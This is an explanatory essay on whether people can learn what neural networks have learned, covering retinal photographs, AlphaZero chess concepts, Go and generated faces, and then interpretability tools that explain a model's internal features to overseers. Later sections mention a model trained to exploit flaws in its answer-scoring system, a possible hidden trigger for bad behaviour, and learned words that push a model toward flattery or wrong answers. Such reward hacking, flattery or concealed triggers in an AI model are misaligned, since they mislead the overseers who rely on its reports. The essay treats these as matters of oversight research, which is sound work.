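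The way novices respond to an explanation is more useful. If they improve a lot on new cases after a short instruction, and begin to make the same mistakes as experts, they have probably learned a cue that the experts use. Biederman and Shiffrar found both the improvement and the shared mistakes, though not with new photographs. They also give an example with drawings of seven tanks, which most people cannot sort into NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks until they read that the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets with completely rounded backs.

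If accuracy levels off well below the experts' and further explanation does not help, the rest of the skill probably depends on practice. The years that sexers spend on unusual types fit this account. Wine experts' better memory, which their vocabulary does not seem to explain, also fits, though that evidence is weaker. A wine can contain up to 800 volatile compounds, and recognising a wine may depend on combinations that are hard to put into words, as with information-integration categories. But a failed search does not rule out a simple cue, since Biederman had looked for one for almost twenty years before he met Carlson.

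It therefore makes sense to look for a cue first, by asking an expert to mark the important part of many examples and then comparing the marked parts. This takes little time, and even a partial rule can save a trainee months. The researchers who taught ophthalmologists to tell male from female retinas in photographs had no human expert to ask, so they had to begin with the neural network.

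## Teaching people distinctions that a machine learned first

Researchers who want to teach people what a neural network has learned must work backwards from its answers and the numbers inside it, because it cannot confirm that a sketch is right, as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson did. They looked for a description they could give to doctors when they studied retinal photographs. In chess, they used the program to choose examples and left the players to work out what the examples showed.

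### From a network to a description

Delavari and colleagues trained a network to classify about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes as male or female. Heat maps made from the network highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To find out which features of these areas mattered, the researchers had a program alter photographs until the network classified them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges, while the discs in the "female" versions faded.

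The researchers wrote down 14 guesses from these pictures, such as that male eyes have more branching vessels. They measured each property in 100 new photographs, and nine of the guesses passed. (Ten differences in their results were statistically significant by the usual threshold, but they counted and retested nine.) Five of the nine also passed a test on another 400 photographs. The vessels in male eyes were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearer the temple. The area around the disc was also darker in male eyes.

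The second test was worth doing because when researchers pick out the largest differences in a small sample, some of those differences are partly due to chance. Men and women differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 in the next 400. The difference in optic disc size shrank from 0.71 to 0.12 and failed the second test.

These tests show that male and female eyes differ, but not that the network uses the differences. To find out, someone would have to change one property of a photograph, such as the darkness around the disc, and see whether the network's answer changed. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) did test one possible cue directly on a network. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a visible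 pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they cannot have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it was probably relying on something else.

A doctor may not care whether the network uses a difference, as long as it is real, but an overseer who wants to predict the network's mistakes needs to know.

### Fifteen minutes of training

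Delavari and colleagues asked people to pick out the male eye in 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male and one female eye, and gave no feedback. The participants then had about 15 minutes of training. They watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs, finding out the right answer each time. Afterwards they took the 100-pair test again.

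| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where finding the cue was harder than learning to use it.

Both groups did worse in the final test than in practice. The practice photographs may have been easier, or people may have been adjusting to the feedback as they went. A separate test of how well people recognise unfamiliar objects predicted their practice scores but not how much they improved. Among the ophthalmologists, the link with practice scores depended mostly on one person. As in Pashler and Mozer's experiments with exaggerated examples, performance during a lesson was a poor guide to what people could do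 afterwards.

All participants received both the description and the practice. Without a group that only practised, the experiment cannot show how much the description contributed. It also had no group that took the test twice without training, though people who are close to guessing and get no feedback probably learn little from a test.

### Comparing people with the network

The network did not choose between pairs. It gave each photograph a score, which was higher the more strongly it classified the eye as male. Researchers usually summarise such scores with the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of male photographs correctly called male against the share of female ones wrongly called male, as the cutoff between the two answers moves. This may sound unrelated to choosing between two pictures, but the area has a simple meaning:

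AUC = P(*M* > *F*) + ½ × P(*M* = *F*)

*M* is the score of a randomly chosen male photograph and *F* is the score of a randomly chosen female one. The AUC is therefore the share of such pairs the network would get right if it always chose the photograph with the higher score as the male one and settled ties with a coin toss.

Suppose three male photographs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three female ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first male photograph outscores all three female ones, and the other two each outscore two, so the male photograph scores higher in seven of the nine male-female pairs and the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. But a cutoff of 0.5 mislabels one male and one female photograph, so only four of the six, or 67%, get the right label.

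Accuracy is usually lower with single photographs than with pairs. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d′* standard deviations apart, and the cutoff is midway between them, the two are:

accuracy with pairs = Φ(*d′* / √2)

accuracy with single photographs = Φ(*d′* / 2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. A later network shows the gap between AUC and accuracy in practice, with an AUC of 0.75 but an accuracy of 69% (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*).

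The network in the 2023 experiment had an AUC of 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. The trained people chose correctly in 66% of pairs, so they did about as well as the network or slightly worse, though the comparison is rough because the sets of photographs differed. Delavari and colleagues say the result is consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But two observers can both score 66% while getting different pairs right, so a better test would be whether people and the network make the same mistakes, as Biederman and Shiffrar found novices and chick sexers did.

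The network was also weak compared with one that another team trained on nearly 1.8 million images, which reached an AUC of 0.97. Corrected for guessing, that network scored 94% and the trained people scored 32%, about a third of the performance evidently possible from retinal photographs.

### Whether the description was enough

The formula for pairs also gives a rough estimate of how much the five differences could help. In the set of 400 photographs, male and female eyes differed in the number of vessel junctions by 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who always chose the eye with more junctions would be right in about 58% of pairs. If all five differences were independent, their combined *d′* would be 0.55 (the square root of the sum of the squared individual *d′* values), and someone using all five would be right in about 65% of pairs.

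That is probably too generous. The vessels' total length, branches and junctions all measure the same thing, and nobody can count 350 junctions by eye. Yet people scored 66%. The test photographs may have shown larger differences than the set of 400 did, or people may have learned something during practice that the presentation didn't include.

The earlier experiment by Dieck and colleagues suggests that practice alone would not have achieved much. They covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how the network's answers changed. This led them to the area around the optic disc, where they noticed that certain vessels tend to leave the disc at a narrower angle in female eyes. They explained this in an online quiz, gave people 50 photographs to practise on with feedback, and tested them on 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% correct, and the best scored around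 70%. The network classified 82.9% of photographs correctly.

The quiz seems to have used single photographs, which are harder than pairs. By the formulas above, 66% with pairs corresponds to about 61% with single photographs, so the format explains only part of the gap. The two experiments also used different people and photographs. Still, both included 50 practice trials with feedback, and people learned much more when the description was better.

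Neither experiment tested how long the skill lasted or whether it carried over to diseased eyes. The 2025 study gives some reason to doubt that it would carry over. In healthy eyes, the heat maps highlighted much the same areas in both sexes, but in people with diabetic eye disease they highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Cues that a doctor learned from healthy eyes might therefore work less well on diseased ones.

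### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers who study chess programs have to look at sequences of positions, because a chess idea may involve a plan that takes ten moves, whereas a description of a retina concerns what is visible in one picture.

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns that people do not already have concepts for. (An earlier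 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.)

For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, *v*, which gives a weight to each number. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, written *v* · *z*, measures how strongly the concept is present. To find *v*, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with lines that it rated worse:

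minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*vₙ*|

subject to *v* · *zₜ*⁺ ≥ *v* · *zₜ*⁻ for every move *t* up to *T*

Here *zₜ*⁺ is the list of numbers after *t* moves of the best line of play, and *zₜ*⁻ is the list after *t* moves of a worse one. The first line of the formula keeps the weights small and makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on few numbers. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the best line of play as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so the inequality has to hold by some margin.

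Suppose the network produced only three numbers per position, the margin is 1, and there are two comparisons.

| Comparison | Best line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 2, −3 |
| Second | 1, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | −2, 2, 1 |

With only the first comparison, the smallest solution is a weight of −1/3 on the third number, where the lines differ most. This weight fails on the second comparison, because there the third number is higher in the best line. The smallest solution that satisfies both comparisons is a weight of 0.5 on the second number. Extra comparisons therefore help remove accidental patterns, and Schut and colleagues added more by using worse lines that split off from the best one at later moves.

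### Keeping the teachable and unfamiliar concepts

This method produces many lists of weights, and some of them describe familiar ideas or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues first checked whether another program could learn each concept. They found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, and it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This check removed 97.6% of the concepts.

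They then checked whether each concept was novel. They collected the patterns that arise in AlphaZero's network when it processes its own games and when it processes grandmasters' games. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

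The novelty test shows only that an idea leaves a clearer trace in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. A grandmaster might know the idea but rarely get to use it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a different reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. In another strong chess network, they could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas people lack, or may hold familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

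### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together.

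| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, the first grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the squares around the opponent's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Later in the line, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The sacrifice worked because of the weakened squares, and the same position would have been lost without the pawn move.

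A second puzzle for the same concept involved slowly repositioning pieces and then sacrificing a pawn in front of the player's own king. A grandmaster called this plan "not natural". Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are both familiar ideas in chess, but AlphaZero combined them at unexpected moments. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than people do, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, the player who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

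The study had no control group. The later puzzles might have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The players may also have learned the more general lesson that these puzzles had strange answers. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that world-class players already search for unobvious moves. To help rule it out, the researchers could have had a second group study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. They made this comparison with their computer student but not with people.

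The gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With that pattern and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still more than luck would usually produce.

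The experiment was too small to identify a concept that people cannot learn, so the five concepts on which the players failed to improve may still be learnable. Schut and colleagues say that differences in how teachable the concepts were, the difficulty of the puzzles and overthinking may have affected the scores. But the same pattern could occur if every concept were equally learnable. If a player's chance of solving any puzzle rose from 25% to 47%, with four puzzles before and four after, the expected result for 13 concepts would be about eight gains, three ties and two losses, which matches the actual result.

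### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have studied with superhuman programs for years, so their games can show the effects of much longer exposure. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that seemed to break old traditions. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the most famous of these, move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A similar program became available to the public in 2017.

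Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a program to estimate how much worse each move was than the program's own choice. Players' moves improved after AlphaGo. Moves not seen in earlier games became more common and more closely associated with good play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes a remarkable increase in innovation in the opening.

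*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it less likely that Go players improved for reasons other than the new programs, such as better online practice. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The article also reports that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program, and that the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

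But players can make better moves without learning new concepts. *Hybrid social learning* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying them. Opening positions recur, so a player can memorise the program's moves there, and those moves will score well because a program also grades them. Even a move that is new to human games may come straight from a computer. Improvement late in the game, where positions rarely repeat, would be better evidence that players had learned something they could apply to new positions.

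Most of the gap between human players and machines also remains. No person has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600. Some of the machine's advantage comes from calculating more continuations than a person can, and people couldn't learn to do that from lessons about concepts.

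### Guessing a machine's labels

In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested whether people can work out, without any teaching, how a network classifies images. They used adversarial images, which are designed or altered to make a network give a wrong answer. One network, for example, classified a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus. Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 of these images and asked which of two labels the machine had chosen. One was its real answer, and the other was a random label from the rest of the set. People picked the machine's answer about three quarters of the time.

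Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2020 that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than this suggests. It depended heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenters used. People can easily match yellow and black stripes to a school bus rather than, say, a violin, but choosing between two labels that both fit is much harder.

Choosing between labels is also easier than predicting a network's output. People can infer from the two names what sort of resemblance to look for. The ophthalmologists couldn't do this with "male" and "female", because they didn't know how either kind of retina should look.

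### Spotting faces that a computer made

The signs that a computer generated a face may change by next year, unlike the differences between male and female retinas. People, rather than a network, also picked out these signs, such as an extra tooth. Studies that teach people the signs are still useful because they test short lessons on large groups, often with untrained people for comparison.

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training. Trainees saw faces with faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the faults again. In the main test, they saw a real and a generated face side by side and chose which was generated. Other people took the test without training.

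Ordinary participants were right 42% of the time without training and 48% with it. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 54% and 64%.

A score of 42% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be luck. These people noticed a real difference between the faces but mislabelled it, because the generated faces looked more real to them. They would have scored 58% if they had chosen the opposite face every time. Training brought them close to 50%, so it seems to have taught them to distrust a misleading impression but given them no reliable cue to replace it. Only the super-recognisers scored clearly above chance after training.

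Trained people also looked for longer. Among ordinary participants, those with training took 4.1 seconds per pair, compared with 2.2 for those without. Perhaps any instruction to look carefully would have helped, although people who took longer were not reliably more accurate.

A pair always contains one generated face, so people cannot do better simply by becoming more suspicious, but they can appear to when they judge one face at a time. In a separate experiment with single faces, ordinary participants identified 31% of the generated faces without training and 51% with it. But trained people were also more likely to call any face "not real", and after Gray and colleagues corrected for this, trained ordinary participants still did no better than guessing.

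The same problem affects *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which randomly assigned 184 people to training or a control group. The trained group scored 2.79 percentage points higher overall. It got better at identifying generated faces but worse at identifying real ones, so part of the change was probably a greater tendency to call any face fake.

Other results vary. Gray and colleagues describe a study in which training and constant feedback raised accuracy by about 10 points. In another study they describe, three kinds of training produced scores of around 60%, compared with 51% for a control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two studies of morphed photographs, which blend different people's faces, suggest one reason for the variation. Training worked when the images contained obvious faults such as blurred hair, but not when the researchers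 had removed those faults and taught subtler signs.

A lesson based on faults therefore becomes less useful as generators improve. Gray and colleagues' participants did worse than people in earlier studies, probably because the faces came from a newer generator. In another study that Gray and colleagues cite, the benefit of training lasted at least 20 days, but that study tested memory, not how people would cope with the next generator. Software does not fully solve the problem either. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) describes current automatic detectors as not accurate enough to tell real content from fake.

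### How much reached the learner

The experiments with lessons used different tasks, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | What learners received | Without training | With training | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieck and colleagues, single retinas | One described cue, 50 practice photographs | 50% expected by chance | 54% | 82.9% |
| Delavari and colleagues, pairs of retinas | Several described cues, 50 practice pairs | 52% | 66% | AUC of 0.66 and 0.73 |
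| Schut and colleagues, chess | Example positions with AlphaZero's play | 25% | 47% | 100%, since its moves were the answers |
| Gray and colleagues, pairs of faces, ordinary participants | Described faults, 10 practice faces | 42% | 48% | No machine tested |

People improved whether they were given a description or unnamed examples, but no experiment compared the two methods on the same material. The grandmasters also had more than labelled examples, because AlphaZero's lines of play showed what each move was for and they had decades of knowledge to help them interpret those lines. A novice who saw the same lines would probably have learned much less. But novices did as well as specialists with the retinas, because they learned from the presentation what to look for.

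Neither case clearly shows learners coming to see something that had been invisible to them. Ophthalmologists already had words for blood vessels and for dark areas around the optic disc. They did not know that these properties differ between men and women, which a few sentences and pictures could teach them. The grandmasters already knew about sacrifices and weak squares, and had to learn to weigh them differently. They improved even though they had no single word for the new combination.

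These successes may be unrepresentative, because the researchers selected what to teach. Delavari and colleagues could test only differences they had noticed and could measure. Schut and colleagues kept less than 3% of the concepts they found, only those that a weaker program could learn from a small set of examples. The rest of what the machines had learned may be harder to teach.

The gap between 66% and the best network's 97% on retinas could be due to more cues that nobody has described yet. It could also be due to many weak signs useful only in combination, as with information-integration categories. In that case a better description might not help much, and people would need prompt feedback on many more cases than the 50 practice pairs the ophthalmologists had.

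## Explaining a model's internal features to overseers

The retina and chess researchers each taught people a handful of distinctions from one network. A large language model may contain millions of features, too many to study by hand, so researchers mostly rely on other AI models to describe them. These descriptions help an overseer only if they are accurate and the overseer can use them.

### How a feature gets a label

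A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activity. It approximates each list of numbers inside the model as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*e* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Here *e* is the model's list of numbers at one point in a text or image, and *b* is a list that stays the same for every input. Each *d* is a pattern in the dictionary, and the *z* in front of it measures how active that pattern is. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce *e* as closely as it can while keeping most *z* values at zero. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this training requires the patterns to make sense to people. Someone has to work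 out afterwards what each pattern responds to.

A team at OpenAI automated that step for language models in 2023, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted it to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). For each feature, they found the ten images that activated it most. An AI model read captions for small patches of five of these images, along with the feature's activity on each patch, and wrote a label. An AI model then used the label and patch captions to predict the feature's activity on patches of the other five images and of five random ones. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

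A label can do well on such a test and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all apologies, so the labelling model writes "apology". The test uses five more apologies, with activity of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, and five random passages with no activity. Predicting 10 for every apology and 0 for everything else gives a correlation of 0.99.

Now suppose someone tests the same label on ten passages from the feature's whole range.

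| Passage | Actual activity | Predicted from "apology" | Predicted from "giving someone unwelcome news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology for a late delivery | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Apology for a billing error | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal of a refund | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Worrying test results for a patient | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejection of a job applicant | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Notice of a price rise | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Apology quoted in a history book | 1 | 10 | 0 |
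| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Football score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these passages, "apology" scores 0.42 and the phrase scores 0.91. The earlier test could not have shown which label was better, because both give the same predictions for apologies and for passages with no bad news. An overseer who trusted the label "apology" would look for an apology when the feature activated during a refund refusal, much as a learner who equates *syr* with "cheese" would mistakenly call cottage cheese *syr*.

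A label that predicts a feature's activity well may still describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. Šekrst and Geld note that such a label can fail when the data change. Researchers get better evidence by altering the feature and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". After they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This evidence is convincing, but it took a lot of human effort to get it for a single prompt.

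Measures that take less effort give inconsistent results about which features people can understand. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their label scores with several standard measures, such as how closely the autoencoder reproduces the original activity and how few patterns it uses at once. These measures did not correlate with the label scores or with one another.

### How human readers judge the labels

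A few studies have checked the automatic scores against people. In *C²R* (2026), three people labelled 30 features of a small language model, and each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active. Their predictions matched an AI judge's 97.3% of the time. The features' scores from people and from the AI judge had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because if a feature is inactive in most passages, judges can agree very often just by predicting "inactive".

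In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. One researcher's verdicts on plausibility matched the automatic ones for 38 features, and the other's matched for 37. But plausibility is a weak test, because the interpretation "apology" would look plausible to anyone who saw only the feature's strongest examples.

Both studies used people to check an AI judge. Neither tested whether people could learn to recognise a feature, or whether knowing about it helped them predict what the model would do.

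### Turning activity directly into text

Newer methods don't need a fixed list of features. In a task called LatentQA, an AI model receives another model's internal activity and a question about it, such as what conversational style the other model is using, and answers in words. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, for example because they told the other model to talk like a pirate. Models trained this way are called activation oracles, and *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends them to image generators.

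A question can suggest its own answer, however. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at the AI company Anthropic that needs no question. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a short description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that the model had been reading. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original numbers. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

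FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average)

Both errors are average squared distances. An FVE of 0 means the method does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The method reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The descriptions have helped researchers make discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began using it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

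The researchers also used descriptions to change a model's behavior. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

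But many individual claims in the descriptions are false. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and put more trust in claims that recur at several points in the text.

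*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes an experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which Claude deliberately wrote false summaries for the initial training. Using false summaries instead of normal ones lowered the finished system's FVE only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68, but the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 7.6% to 0.7%. The FVE may have changed so little because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for reconstruction.

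So a description can allow good reconstruction without being true. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that text can identify an internal state without explaining what it does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The experiment with false summaries used an old, small model and little data, and descriptions of larger models are more accurate. But an overseer still can't easily tell which sentences in a fluent description to believe.

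### Whether overseers need new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by Hewitt and colleagues, starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. This makes understanding AI partly a communication problem, in which people need words for the machine's concepts and ways to teach it their own. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good new word is general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. Labels for features are often too vague. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for labelling features, warns an AI judge about labels such as "things" and "important words". In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that current human languages "are not up to the challenge", because models build their concepts from trillions of words of text and other training.

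One reply is that a phrase may be enough. In the example above, four ordinary words described the feature much better than "apology" did. Phrases are longer, but the efficient communication argument implies that a short name is worth learning only for a feature that people need to discuss often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work gives some support to this reply. They had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had picked up dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help the agents. Descriptions in ordinary sentences often named that idea, and agents given these descriptions could find the cause of the habits even without the model's training data. Existing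 words were enough here once they could be combined freely. But the investigators were AI agents, and people had already invented and written about the connecting idea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some of the information in a model is "unverbalizable", so sentences may not capture everything. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it. This possibility is the strongest argument for going beyond existing vocabulary, but a new word would not be enough by itself, because someone would still have to show people what it refers to.

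The other main reply is that coining a word for a feature does not by itself help people understand it. People who heard the name "leebish" still had to learn from examples and feedback which aliens it applied to. Easily named colours and shapes helped people learn categories because the names were already familiar, which a newly coined name is not. A coined word might still help a team of overseers keep track of a feature and compare notes on it once they have learned to recognise it some other way.

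### Teaching a new word to a model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues tested new words on a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They then froze every other number in the model, so training could change only the new embedding.

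Each training example contained a question and a request for, say, a "~short answer", with the new token in place of "~short". It also contained one reply that showed the concept and one ordinary reply. Training adjusted the token's embedding to make the first reply more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary reply. Each new word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions. These words could appear in the model's input but not in its output.

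The researchers trained words for seven concepts and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training replies each word closed:

share of gap closed = (*x* − *base*) / (*target* − *base*)

For the concept of short answers, *base* is the average length of the model's usual replies (787 words), *target* is the average length of the training replies (90 words), and *x* is the average length of replies to prompts containing the new word. Using the word closed 105% of the gap between *base* and *target*, so these replies averaged about 55 words, shorter than the training replies.

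Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each new word meant. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised Gemma's answers to twelve questions as a single instruction. In a check they call plug-in evaluation, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with this instruction. They also replaced it with single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
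|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Long descriptions worked far better than single existing words and almost as well as the new words. The difference in averages between the descriptions and the new words comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Excluding that concept, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. The experiment therefore supports the view that, for simple concepts such as these, a long enough phrase can take the place of a new word.

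However, the descriptions are not purely Gemma's own account. Gemini had access to Gemma's full answers, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that its summary for "like" may be based on how often Gemma used the word rather than on Gemma's description of it.

A description can also produce the right behaviour in a model while misleading a reader. The description of the wrong-answer concept specified random words or strings of characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. It made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training replies. A person who read it would expect gibberish, but the concept was only that the answer is incorrect.

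The researchers also tried a concept closer to the unfamiliar ones that motivated their argument: a reply to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference reply. With a new word trained for this concept, 67% of Gemma's replies met the standard, compared with 28% when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. People can understand the definition easily enough, but few could pick out the more probable of two replies, so their difficulty would be in sorting the replies rather than in lacking a word.

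### A synonym that people would not recognise

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. The list included "lack", which they assumed was a mistake. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One of these replies, a tiramisu recipe, was little more than the names of three ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word.

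Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look odd or unrelated to people but affect models in much the same way as the new word. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering. Not every strange request shortens replies, since asking for a "record" answer closed none of the gap for single-sentence answers. But some people might guess that a "lack answer" means a bare one. The researchers did not ask people what the phrase might mean, though this would be easy to test.

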